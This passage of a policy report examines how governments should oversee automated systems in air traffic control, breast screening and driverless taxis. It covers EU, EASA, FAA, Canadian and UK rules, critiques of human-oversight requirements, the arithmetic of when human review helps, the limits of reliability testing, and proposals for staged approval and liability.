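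Keeping a specialist engineer on site at all times would have cost a further £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. The review preferred to have one there in busy periods, which would cost less. Knowledge can also be lost when engineers retire. The review expects that the people who understand the old flight-planning system will have left by 2030, the year its much-delayed replacement is due.

Reducing the service to a level that staff can handle safely costs less than keeping a full manual workforce, and it kept air traffic safe when NATS did it in August 2023. It works best if the agency decides in advance which users get priority and tells them early. NATS exempted some priority flights from the limits, but airlines complained that they learned of the problem too late to prepare. A screening programme can reduce its service more easily because postponing routine appointments for a few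 days does little harm.

A separately written backup program can protect against software errors that extra equipment running the same program can't. If two programs each fail on one flight plan in a million, and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same plan about once in a trillion plans, compared with once in a million for two copies of one program. Real programs are rarely that independent, because two teams can misread the same specification or find the same case difficult. In the UK failure, the specification was right and the code was wrong, so a separately written program would probably have processed the plan correctly.

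NATS uses different software for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio. It said the main obstacle to having a second flight-planning program was the cost of developing, integrating and checking it. It also said it knew of no other air traffic service that had one.

An easier protection would be for the software to set a faulty plan aside and continue with the rest. NATS objected that the software couldn't determine whether one plan or many had a problem, so stopping was safer. The review still concluded that the design should have handled such data better. The manufacturer agreed, with hindsight, that the backup should not have received a plan that had just stopped the main system.

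### Skills that can safely disappear

Keeping every old skill would waste time that staff could spend on more useful training. None of the 16 pilots in the 747 experiment practised navigating by radio beacons alone, which may be acceptable if the aircraft has another way to navigate. A machine can replace the person as a backup if it doesn't depend on software, sensors or data that might make the main one fail, can handle enough of the workload, and passes regular tests under realistic conditions. The UK backup could handle enough of the workload, but it depended on something that could also make the main system fail.

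A safe stop can replace a human fallback if stopping endangers nobody and the service can wait for repairs. A metro train can often stop this way, but an aircraft in flight can't, so its pilots must still be able to diagnose false instrument readings. An agency also has to consider what happens if many machines stop at once, as driverless taxis did in the San Francisco power cut.

People still need the skills to check a machine while it is working, even if they have a perfect backup for when it fails. A hospital could postpone routine colonoscopies whenever its AI failed, but its doctors would still need to recognise adenomas well enough to find those the software misses and dismiss its false alarms.

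## What laws and regulators require

Rules on automated systems mostly require that a person is involved and has the power to intervene, and some also require training. Few laws require a hospital to check that its endoscopists still notice what the software misses, although a hospital may choose to maintain their skills. One of the most detailed rules is Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers the AI systems the Act classifies as high-risk.

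### Article 14, clause by clause

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it, such as a hospital or road authority. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text.

Under paragraph 1, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The article doesn't define "effectively" or state how many errors a reviewer must catch.

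The purpose of human oversight under paragraph 2 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. A reviewer who stops the most harmful errors could satisfy the paragraph without achieving synergy or even augmentation.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

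Paragraph 4 lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- (b) remain aware of automation bias
- (c) interpret its output correctly
- (d) decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- (e) interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

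Clause (b) is weak because people can know about a bias and still have it. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, warning professionals that the AI might lead to discrimination made no measurable difference to how often they followed the AI. Clause (e) suits screening software, which a hospital can switch off for a day. It would be much harder to apply to software that separates aircraft, because halting the software is safe only if controllers can take over all the traffic.

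Paragraph 5 covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The second check helps less if both reviewers mistake one person for another because they look alike.

Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article expressly requires anyone to measure how many of the system's errors these people catch.

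### Which systems it covers, and when

Article 14 was due to apply to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it in an amending law that took effect on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). In the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), legislators blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The new dates depend on how the Act classifies a system. The examples below are interpretations of the Act's categories, not official rulings.

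| System | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| AI safety software for managing road traffic | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that assesses travellers' health risk at a border, as Eva did | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that reads mammograms, as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| AI safety components in aircraft, trains and cars | Not directly |

Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A road authority that installs a system in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applies.

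The amending law also weakened a separate duty on AI literacy. Organisations must still take measures to help their staff understand AI, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to be competent.

Much public automation is outside the Act. Its definition of AI covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, which probably excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Most train protection systems, TCAS and the UK's failed flight-planning software appear to work this way. A government that relied on the Act alone would miss some of the systems whose failures have done the most damage.

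### Aircraft, trains and cars

The EU regulates vehicles, mainline railways and civil aviation largely through their own safety laws. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 2* shows that only a few provisions of the AI Act apply to AI in these products, mainly those on classification, real-world testing and amendments to other laws. Article 14, which covers human oversight, does not apply. Officials who write new technical rules for these sectors must instead take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "into account". They can therefore adapt human oversight to a cockpit, but they can also require less of it than Article 14 does.

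This makes some sense, because aviation and rail regulators already license staff, approve equipment and investigate accidents, and a general rule about stop buttons would add little to a pilot's training. But the division leaves gaps. For example, the EU's main directive on railway equipment excludes metros, so driverless metros still seem to be governed mostly by national law.

The amending law also lets member states approve real-world trials of AI in these sectors to check whether it meets the Act's requirements, including Article 14. These trials could measure how well people oversee a system before anyone writes a binding rule for it.

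### Europe's levels of AI in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is preparing its own rules. In a 2026 paper on its approach to AI, EASA acknowledges that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It sorts AI systems into four levels according to their relationship with the user. The comparisons in the right-hand column are illustrative and are not EASA's classifications.

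| Level | Relationship | Comparable system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Provides information without making decisions | A weather display |
| 1 | Assists the person | SMART's suggested routes |
| 2 | Cooperates or collaborates with the person | An agent that issues instructions while a controller supervises |
| 3 | Advanced automation, with the person remote or absent | An agent that separates aircraft with nobody in the control room |

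The levels describe how much authority the machine has but don't specify how long a person has to check its decisions. A controller supervising a Level 2 agent might have 13 minutes to check its solution to one conflict and one minute for another. Any requirement for human oversight at that level would need to account for this difference.

EASA's first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, covers Levels 1 and 2. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal includes guidance on AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to build this framework into the rules for each part of aviation. EASA lists the rules on air traffic management and controllers' licences among those affected. For Level 3, EASA (2026) has published only a draft concept paper, which sets out its thinking but is not binding. It took comments on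 the draft until 12 August 2026.

In an article published by allAfrica, Cindy Hendrikse, an aviation law researcher who worked as an air traffic services officer in Johannesburg, writes that no explicit international standard requires national regulators to certify automated air traffic control systems or AI. South Africa's regulator therefore doesn't require certification, and it is short of skilled inspectors.

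Hendrikse also surveyed controllers in several countries. None knew how their own operations already used AI, and most used workarounds for the limits of automated systems. The article gives no sample size, so we can't tell how typical these answers are. But clause (a) of Article 14 would require controllers to understand a tool's limits, and they can hardly do that if they don't know the tool uses AI.

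### The FAA's approach

The FAA has no equivalent of EASA's levels. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* proposes bringing AI into aircraft gradually, using existing safety processes and starting with lower-risk uses. It distinguishes AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in service, which is harder to approve because its behaviour can change after testing. It also says engineers should treat AI as a tool and not describe it as a person, so that responsibility stays with the people who design and use it.

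The roadmap deals mainly with aircraft, so it doesn't settle what a traffic manager using SMART must be able to do. The FAA is also in an awkward position because it both regulates aviation and runs US air traffic control. A separate office within the agency oversees the air traffic service, but both report to the same administrator. This makes Representative Beyer's demand for independently verified testing of SMART more reasonable than if an outside regulator had to approve the tool.

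### Rules for government decisions

Another group of rules covers decisions about individuals, such as whether to pay a benefit. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal agencies to complete a questionnaire that determines a system's impact level, from I (little impact, easily reversed) to IV (very high impact, often irreversible). At Levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, people must be able to intervene at defined points, and a person must make the final decision. Canada has amended the directive several times but kept this basic structure.

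Tying oversight to impact saves staff time on minor decisions. But the impact level measures how much harm a wrong decision could do, not whether human review would prevent that decision. If the machine makes better decisions than the official, and the official overrides it wrongly, requiring a human decision at Level IV adds errors to the most serious cases.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to put these practices in place:

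- test the system before using it and assess its likely impact
- monitor its performance afterwards
- train and assess the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- offer people a way to appeal
- take feedback from users and the public.

An agency must stop using a system that doesn't comply unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum presumes that safety-critical functions of traffic control systems are high-impact. Whether SMART counts as high-impact would depend partly on whether the FAA is right that the tool has no role in separating aircraft.

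Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The UK copied this rule and then relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved. Organisations can now make significant decisions this way in more circumstances, but they must tell the person concerned and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, and these limits are relevant to any screening programme that lets software clear cases alone.

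### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other texts that say how people should oversee government algorithms. He sorted them by their main requirement:

| Requirement | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | GDPR |
| Preserve human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive |
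| Make human input "meaningful" | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition |

The counts don't represent all such policies, because Green found the documents through searches and ten of them concern two sets of controversial American tools that predict crime and child neglect.

Green argues that people can't reliably do what any of these policies ask. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve every output. Human discretion often makes decisions worse. London police judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

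Policies that call for "meaningful" human input don't define it precisely, but Green identifies three common elements: power to override the algorithm, understanding of how it works, and consideration of all the relevant information. Officials often already have the power to override, but use it badly. Explanations are a popular way to improve understanding, but they can make people trust wrong answers more. Automation bias interferes with considering all the relevant information, and it persists even after people are trained and told to check the machine. However, according to one of Green's own sources, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

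Some guidance suggests that a decision is really automated if the reviewer almost always agrees with the machine. This could push reviewers into needless overrides. Suppose that a machine gets a share e of yes-or-no decisions wrong and reviewers override a larger share, o. At most e of those overrides can be right, so the share of overrides that are wrong is at least

1 − e/o.

If the machine is wrong in 1% of cases and reviewers override it in 5%, at least 80% of the overrides are mistakes. A low override rate can mean that reviewers are careless or that the machine is good, and only checking the outcomes can distinguish the two.

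### False comfort and misplaced blame

Green also argues that a promise of human oversight makes weak systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because the score is useless if it may not change a sentence, and if it may, the court needed to know whether it was accurate and fair.

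The promise of human oversight can also shift blame to front-line staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the three companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green accepts that the detectives could have investigated more carefully, but the chief and the companies had chosen to use a tool that, by the chief's own account, was wrong 96% of the time.

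The officers were what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The Tempe crash only partly fits the term, because an attentive operator could probably have avoided it. Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The law can keep a person in an automated system without making that person answer for everything the system does. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four managers of the air traffic control company over the Überlingen collision. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the person in the driver's seat immunity from many driving offences while an approved system is driving, and makes a company responsible for how the system drives.

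### Replies to Green

Much of Green's evidence comes from courts, police forces and welfare agencies. Judges predict what a defendant will do, rarely learn what would have happened had they decided differently, and have to weigh more than the risk the algorithm measures. Radiologists, by contrast, look for something already there, and a biopsy can soon show whether a recall was justified. In the Swedish trial, radiologists using AI found more cancers without raising more false alarms. But Vaccaro and colleagues collected laboratory results from many fields and also found that people usually fail to improve on a machine that outperforms them. The difference between fields is a reason to test oversight in each service rather than assume it works in medicine and transport.

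Green also defines human oversight narrowly, as judgment at the moment an algorithm makes a prediction or decision. His criticism therefore applies more to officials who review recommendations than to people who set a screening threshold or decide in what weather a driverless taxi may operate. He favours more institutional oversight of the latter kind.

Another reply is that bad oversight calls for better rules, since a law can require competence, time and authority. Article 26 of the EU AI Act covers competence and authority but doesn't expressly mention time, and a trained official with 48 seconds per case will still struggle. Rules can set specific time limits, as California now does by giving driverless taxi companies 30 seconds to answer emergency officials. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, also recommends practical measures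 to improve oversight instead of abandoning it. Its 2025 paper on human oversight of automated decision-making describes many common assumptions about human overseers as too optimistic.

Better conditions may not be enough if the software makes people less attentive over time. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports his own research, in which people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers and then missed even obvious errors. He warns that American states such as Maryland and Texas, which are now writing human review into law, may mistake a person's presence for judgment. He recommends testing whether staff can still detect failures after long exposure to a system. That test would also help settle the disagreement with Green, because it would show whether training and authority had worked.

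Finally, a person may be necessary even if they don't improve accuracy. Someone wrongly accused of benefit fraud needs an official who can hear their explanation, reverse the decision and take responsibility for it. An appeal can also reveal a fact the software never had, which is when human judgment is most useful. Green objects that appeals come after the harm and depend on people having the knowledge and means to use them. Appeals are even less useful in screening, where a woman whose cancer the software missed doesn't know there is anything to appeal, and they can't undo a collision. The case for appeals is therefore strong for benefits and licences, but it doesn't justify having a person check every mammogram or flight path.

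The table compares the main rules. All of them leave open how well the overseer has to perform.

| Rule | Who must oversee | Powers | Competence | Must anyone test whether oversight works? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | People chosen by the deployer | Monitor, disregard, override, stop | Competence, training and authority | Not expressly |
| EASA's proposals | Depends on the level of AI | Depend on the level | Guidance on human factors | No binding AI rule yet |
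| FAA roadmap | No new role | Those that crews already have | Existing licences and training | The AI's safety, but not oversight separately |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Agency staff | Intervene, with a fail-safe where practicable | Training and assessment | Agencies test the AI and assess operators, but no measure of errors caught |
| Canada's directive | An official, at Levels III and IV | Intervene and make the final decision | Training | Agencies test for bias and monitor outcomes, but not reviewers separately |
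| UK data protection law | Someone meaningfully involved, or a reviewer on request | Change the decision | Guidance calls for competence and authority | No |

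## How a government can set the balance

The main laws don't say how well an overseer must perform, so each agency or licensing body has to set its own standard. It can do so in seven steps:

1. State the decision and its harms. Write down what the software will decide, what a miss and a false alarm would each cost, and who would bear the cost.
2. Measure the person, the machine and the combination on the same cases. For each case, record the person's own judgment, the machine's output, the final decision and the right answer. If no later test settles the right answer, experts can agree on one, as Campagner and colleagues suggest.
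3. Choose the person's role. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that many of the experiments they reviewed would have gone better if the AI had done only the parts at which it was clearly better.
4. Set limits and staffing. Decide where and when the system may run, how many cases each person handles, and what happens when more arrive than staff can manage.
5. Approve the system in stages.
6. Monitor the machine's errors, the errors that reviewers catch and the ones they introduce.
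7. Revise the role, the threshold or the limits when these figures change, and check them again after every significant software update.

The order matters. An agency that signs a contract and cuts staff before it measures anything will have no human baseline left to measure.

### When human review reduces harm

The earlier test of whether a reviewer improves on a machine treated all errors as equally bad. To add harm and cost, let e again be the share of cases that the machine gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of the machine's right answers that the reviewer spoils. Let H be the average harm avoided by correcting an error, S the average harm caused by spoiling a right answer, and K the cost of delay and staff time per case. On average, each reviewed case yields e × c corrected errors and (1 − e) × f spoiled answers, so review reduces total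 harm when

e × c × H > (1 − e) × f × S + K.

Suppose a reviewer catches half of the machine's errors and spoils 1% of its right answers. All errors are equally harmful (H and S are both 1), and review costs nothing.

| Machine's error rate | Gain per case | Loss per case |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0100 | 0.0098 |
| 0.5% | 0.0025 | 0.00995 |

At a 2% error rate, the reviewer corrects 100 errors in 10,000 cases and introduces 98, so review makes almost no difference. If the supplier then cuts the software's error rate to 0.5%, the same reviewer corrects 25 errors and introduces about 100, so an upgrade can make review harmful.

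This result can reverse if the errors that review corrects are more harmful than the ones it introduces. At a 0.5% error rate, review breaks even if they are about four times as harmful. If they are 100 times as harmful, the gain is 0.25, about 25 times the loss. Staff costs raise the saving needed to justify review. If each introduced error costs £100 and each review costs £2 in staff time, correcting an error has to save about £1,200 before review is worthwhile, compared with about £400 if review were free.

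An agency can have people review only the cases where the machine is most likely to be wrong. Suppose that 80% of the errors in the example with a 0.5% error rate fall in a tenth of the cases, such as blurred images or unusual routes. The machine is then wrong in 4% of these cases, so in 1,000 of them a reviewer would correct 20 of its 40 errors and introduce about 10. In the other 9,000 cases, the reviewer would correct five errors and introduce 90. Reviewing only the risky tenth therefore reduces the number of errors, while reviewing every case increases it.

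The catch rate c is often the hardest figure to measure. At a 0.5% error rate, 10,000 cases contain only about 50 errors, so a measured catch rate of 50% could easily be 14 percentage points too high or too low. Planting errors gives a larger sample, but reviewers who expect them may be more alert than usual.

### Why rare disasters resist measurement

A very large H can justify a reviewer who makes ordinary results worse, but the most harmful errors are usually too rare for a trial to count. If a system fails in a share p of independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is

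(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ exp(−np),

which falls to 5% when np is about 3. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided n is above 30.

An agency would need about 30 million hours of operation without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in ten million hours. That would take one machine more than 3,400 years, or 1,000 machines about three and a half years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours.

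*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers a stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Testers running 10,000 copies of such a system would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the last few appear so rarely. Extrapolating from one program's record, Butler and Finelli estimate that it would take 340,000 years to find the last bug that had to be fixed for the program to meet the target.

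Some software is easier to test because it runs rarely and testers can speed it up. By Butler and Finelli's formula, a program that makes one decision a day, each of which takes a tenth of a second to test, would need about 16 months of testing to meet the same target. This might help with planning or forecasting tools, but only if someone can check their answers just as fast. It doesn't help with software that steers a vehicle many times a second. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise concludes that science can justify only fairly modest claims about reliability.

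*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that the 95% figure means a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of getting through the test without a failure. It does not mean the system has a 95% chance of being good enough. To calculate that chance, an analyst needs a prior, which is a judgment of how likely each failure rate was before the test.

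*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues that analysts should put what they already know into the prior, because deliberately cautious bounds can lead to worse decisions later. For example, an agency that compared the upper bound on a new system's error rate with its staff's average error rate could reject a system that was safer than its staff. But suppliers have an interest in optimistic priors, so someone independent should choose the prior.

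### Substitutes for 30 million hours

Agencies can't wait for centuries of testing, so they have to combine weaker kinds of evidence.

| Method | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Many rare or dangerous situations, including takeovers | It covers only what its designers thought to include |
| Near-miss data | Far more events than accidents provide | New software may change how often a near miss becomes an accident |
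| Silent running | Performance on live cases without risk | It doesn't test how staff respond to the machine |
| Safety case | An argument that connects the evidence to a particular use | Its authors usually want approval |

In silent running, the machine processes live cases alongside staff, who do not see its output. The 12-site trial of Google's mammogram software worked this way and showed that the software's threshold needed adjusting. The method suits screening because an image stays the same whoever reads it. In air traffic control, controllers' instructions change where aircraft go, so analysts must simulate what would have happened if the machine had been in charge.

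The same problem arises once a machine has authority. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) points out that a safe outcome after a car brakes doesn't show that the car needed to brake. It also finds that failure records can be dangerously misleading if they don't distinguish misses from false alarms, even when analysts try to use them cautiously. A near-miss log should therefore record the type of error as well as the conditions and the software version.

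A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For software that separates aircraft, the argument might be that the software detects conflicts, that controllers can take over in time, and that a backup works if both fail. Salako and Muhammad describe an approach called Assurance 2.0, which requires explicitly addressing "defeaters", or reasons why part of the argument might be wrong. In the UK flight-planning system, an obvious defeater was that the backup ran the same code as the main system. An independent reviewer with time to look for such flaws is the best protection against a one-sided safety case.

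### Approval in stages

A regulator can use the 3/n bound to limit the risk of each expansion. If the true failure rate is within the bound after n journeys without a serious failure, the expected number of serious failures in the next m journeys is at most about 3m/n. A regulator that accepts up to 0.3 expected failures could therefore approve 10,000 more journeys after 100,000 without a serious failure. At that pace, the record would take about 25 stages to grow tenfold, so most regulators would want other evidence to justify larger steps. Salako and Muhammad describe a Bayesian method for expanding in stages, called confidence bootstrapping, in which safe operation in each stage supports a prediction about the next.

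The software should first run silently, without anyone acting on its output. It can then advise staff, then act within narrow limits, and then act more widely if it does well. Evidence from one stage supports the next only as far as the conditions and the software stay similar. For example, a taxi company's safe record in dry weather is little evidence that its cars will drive safely in snow. After an update, the old record still counts if the agency has good reason to believe that the update didn't make the software less safe.

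The agency should decide in advance which results would send the system back a stage, because it will be under pressure to explain away bad results later. Suppose reviewers normally catch half of planted errors. If they catch only 12 out of 40 one month, the probability of a result that low by chance is under 1%. The agency could respond by giving reviewers fewer cases, limiting the software's authority, or both. It also needs to keep enough fallback capacity to take the work back.

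### Four proposals

Green would replace today's general requirements for human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would have to publish a report justifying the algorithm and giving evidence that staff can oversee it. It would gather this evidence by testing how well people oversee the algorithm in a laboratory, first with laypeople and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan, as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, does for surveillance technology. If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, Green would let the algorithm make most or all of the decision.

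The strongest objection is that some evidence emerges only once a system is in use, so requiring it beforehand could keep out software that would save lives. But silent running and small trials can supply much of this evidence before the software affects many people, and Green also wants monitoring after adoption. Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, sees much merit in Green's approach but warns that it suits some aims better than others. People can readily agree to count deaths and injuries but disagree about what makes a decision fair.

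Laux's own proposal is based on distrust of the overseers, who may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. It has six principles: overseers justify their role with evidence, auditors rotate, groups make some of the decisions, no oversight body holds too much power, people can appeal or sue, and the public can see how oversight works. But these safeguards can undermine competence. Rotation makes it harder for a company to win auditors over, but it may also remove them just as they learn how a system fails. Groups can amplify their members' mistakes, and a controller with one minute to act can't consult a group. Laux accepts some of these trade-offs and suggests limited rotation with a minimum standard of competence. Most of the principles can also apply to auditors and policymakers, who have weeks to decide, without slowing the controller.

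Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sorts decisions into tiers by impact and requires more human involvement in the higher tiers, but a high impact doesn't make a reviewer effective. The tiers do let officials judge impact before they have performance data, and they let suppliers know the rules in advance. They would work better if they set how much evidence an agency must produce rather than which role the person must play.

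A government can also widen the machine's authority as its measured performance improves. The main danger is that authority may be harder to withdraw than to grant, because by the time performance falls, the agency may have lost the staff who could take over. A good record is also weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. Supporters can reply that each expansion should require a working fallback and a safety case, and should be reversed under conditions set in advance.

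A government can combine most of these ideas. It could set the burden of proof according to a system's impact, and the system's authority according to its measured performance, with someone other than the operator checking the measurements. The proposals conflict most over speed, since a public vote on every expansion of a system's authority could take months. An elected body could instead approve the plan and its stages once, then let a regulator decide whether the system has met the conditions for each stage.

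### Three decisions with different answers

A transport licensing body might have to decide whether a driverless taxi should ask a remote worker before crossing a junction where the signals have failed. It would need to compare the harm of a collision with the harm of a blocked street. When one signal fails, K is small and the check is probably worth keeping. In a citywide power cut like San Francisco's, K rises for every car and the check could do more harm than good.

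The licence should therefore let cars ask for help in ordinary conditions, but require them to cope without it when requests surge. In the earlier hypothetical surge, each car asked for help ten times an hour and each request took two minutes. Sixty staff could answer 1,800 requests an hour, enough for 180 cars. A company with 1,000 cars on the road would have to show that the other 820 could cross safely or park out of the way without an answer. Before removing the check entirely, the regulator should see an estimate of how many dangerous crossings staff prevent.

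En route air traffic control needs a different arrangement. If software issued the instructions that keep aircraft apart, an uncorrected error could kill hundreds of people, while a controller who changed a good instruction would usually waste only fuel. H is therefore far larger than S, and controllers often have minutes to use their judgment. The agents in the UK exams also failed the safety standard for trainees. A clean record would take too long to show that the software is safe enough, since a service with 60 sectors open day and night would need 57 years to accumulate 30 million hours.

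For now, controllers should keep making these decisions while the software first runs silently and later advises them. Any move beyond advice would need a safety case, including evidence that controllers can take back a full sector of traffic. TCAS should still take precedence in the last seconds before a possible collision, when a controller has no time to help.

In breast screening, a programme might let software clear the least suspicious mammograms without a human reader. In the German study, 20 of the 1,905 women whom radiologists recalled despite the software's "normal" tag had cancer, or about 94 false alarms for each cancer found. At 16 seconds per examination, one reader would need about 34 hours to find each cancer.

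These readings did more harm than good if a programme considers a missed cancer as bad as 50 false alarms, but slightly more good than harm, before counting staff time, if it considers one as bad as 100. If the tag made the radiologists less careful, and careful reading would have found another 16 cancers with no extra false alarms, the ratio would have been about 52 to one.

This is a close decision, but mistakes are easier to limit than in air traffic control. The programme can audit cleared images and, if the software fails, bring back human readers to reread recent cases. It could reasonably start a trial in which the software clears the lowest-scoring images, after testing the software on its own scanners without acting on the results. People would set the threshold, audit a sample of the cleared images and read the more suspicious ones.

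### Liability, stopping and publication

Liability should fall on whoever has control. Green argues that leaders who adopt a system without evidence that staff can oversee it shouldn't be able to blame those staff when oversight fails, though he wouldn't give staff complete immunity. A workable rule would make the agency or licensed company compensate anyone the system injures, then let it recover the money from the supplier if the software was at fault. Individual staff would be liable for serious misconduct, such as streaming a show instead of watching the road.

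Laux suggests considering liability for overseers, including auditors, where the law doesn't already provide it. Such liability could encourage care, as long as reviewers are liable for rejecting good advice as well as for accepting bad advice.

An agency also needs contractual rights over the software it buys. *The contractual vacuum* argues that someone who lacks the contractual rights or technical means to understand a system's output isn't really overseeing it. The agency should have the right to suspend the system and to obtain records of the software version, later updates and the data behind each decision. These rights are easiest to negotiate before the agency signs the contract.

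The person on duty should be able to stop the system without asking permission if it can stop safely. Air traffic can't simply stop, so the controller on duty should instead be able to return to manual control and reduce traffic to a level staff can handle. A safety officer should be able to suspend the system at every site, and an outside regulator should be able to withdraw its approval. Restarting should require more authority than stopping, because a needless stop usually causes only delay, while a premature restart could repeat an accident.

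*A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recommends regular reports to parliament, the media and the public. Laux would also have agencies publish tests of how well their overseers perform. A useful report would include:

- what the system may decide, under what conditions, and who can stop it
- how the person, the machine and the combination performed on the same cases
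- how many errors reviewers caught and how many they introduced
- how long people waited for a decision or for help, including during emergencies
- accidents, near misses, suspensions and significant software updates
- how the agency weighed misses against false alarms.

Companies may object that some of these figures are trade secrets, as Waymo did with its request rates. A regulator could still require the full data and publish whatever the public needs to judge safety, such as waiting times during a power cut. Details that would help someone attack the system can stay confidential if an independent auditor sees them.
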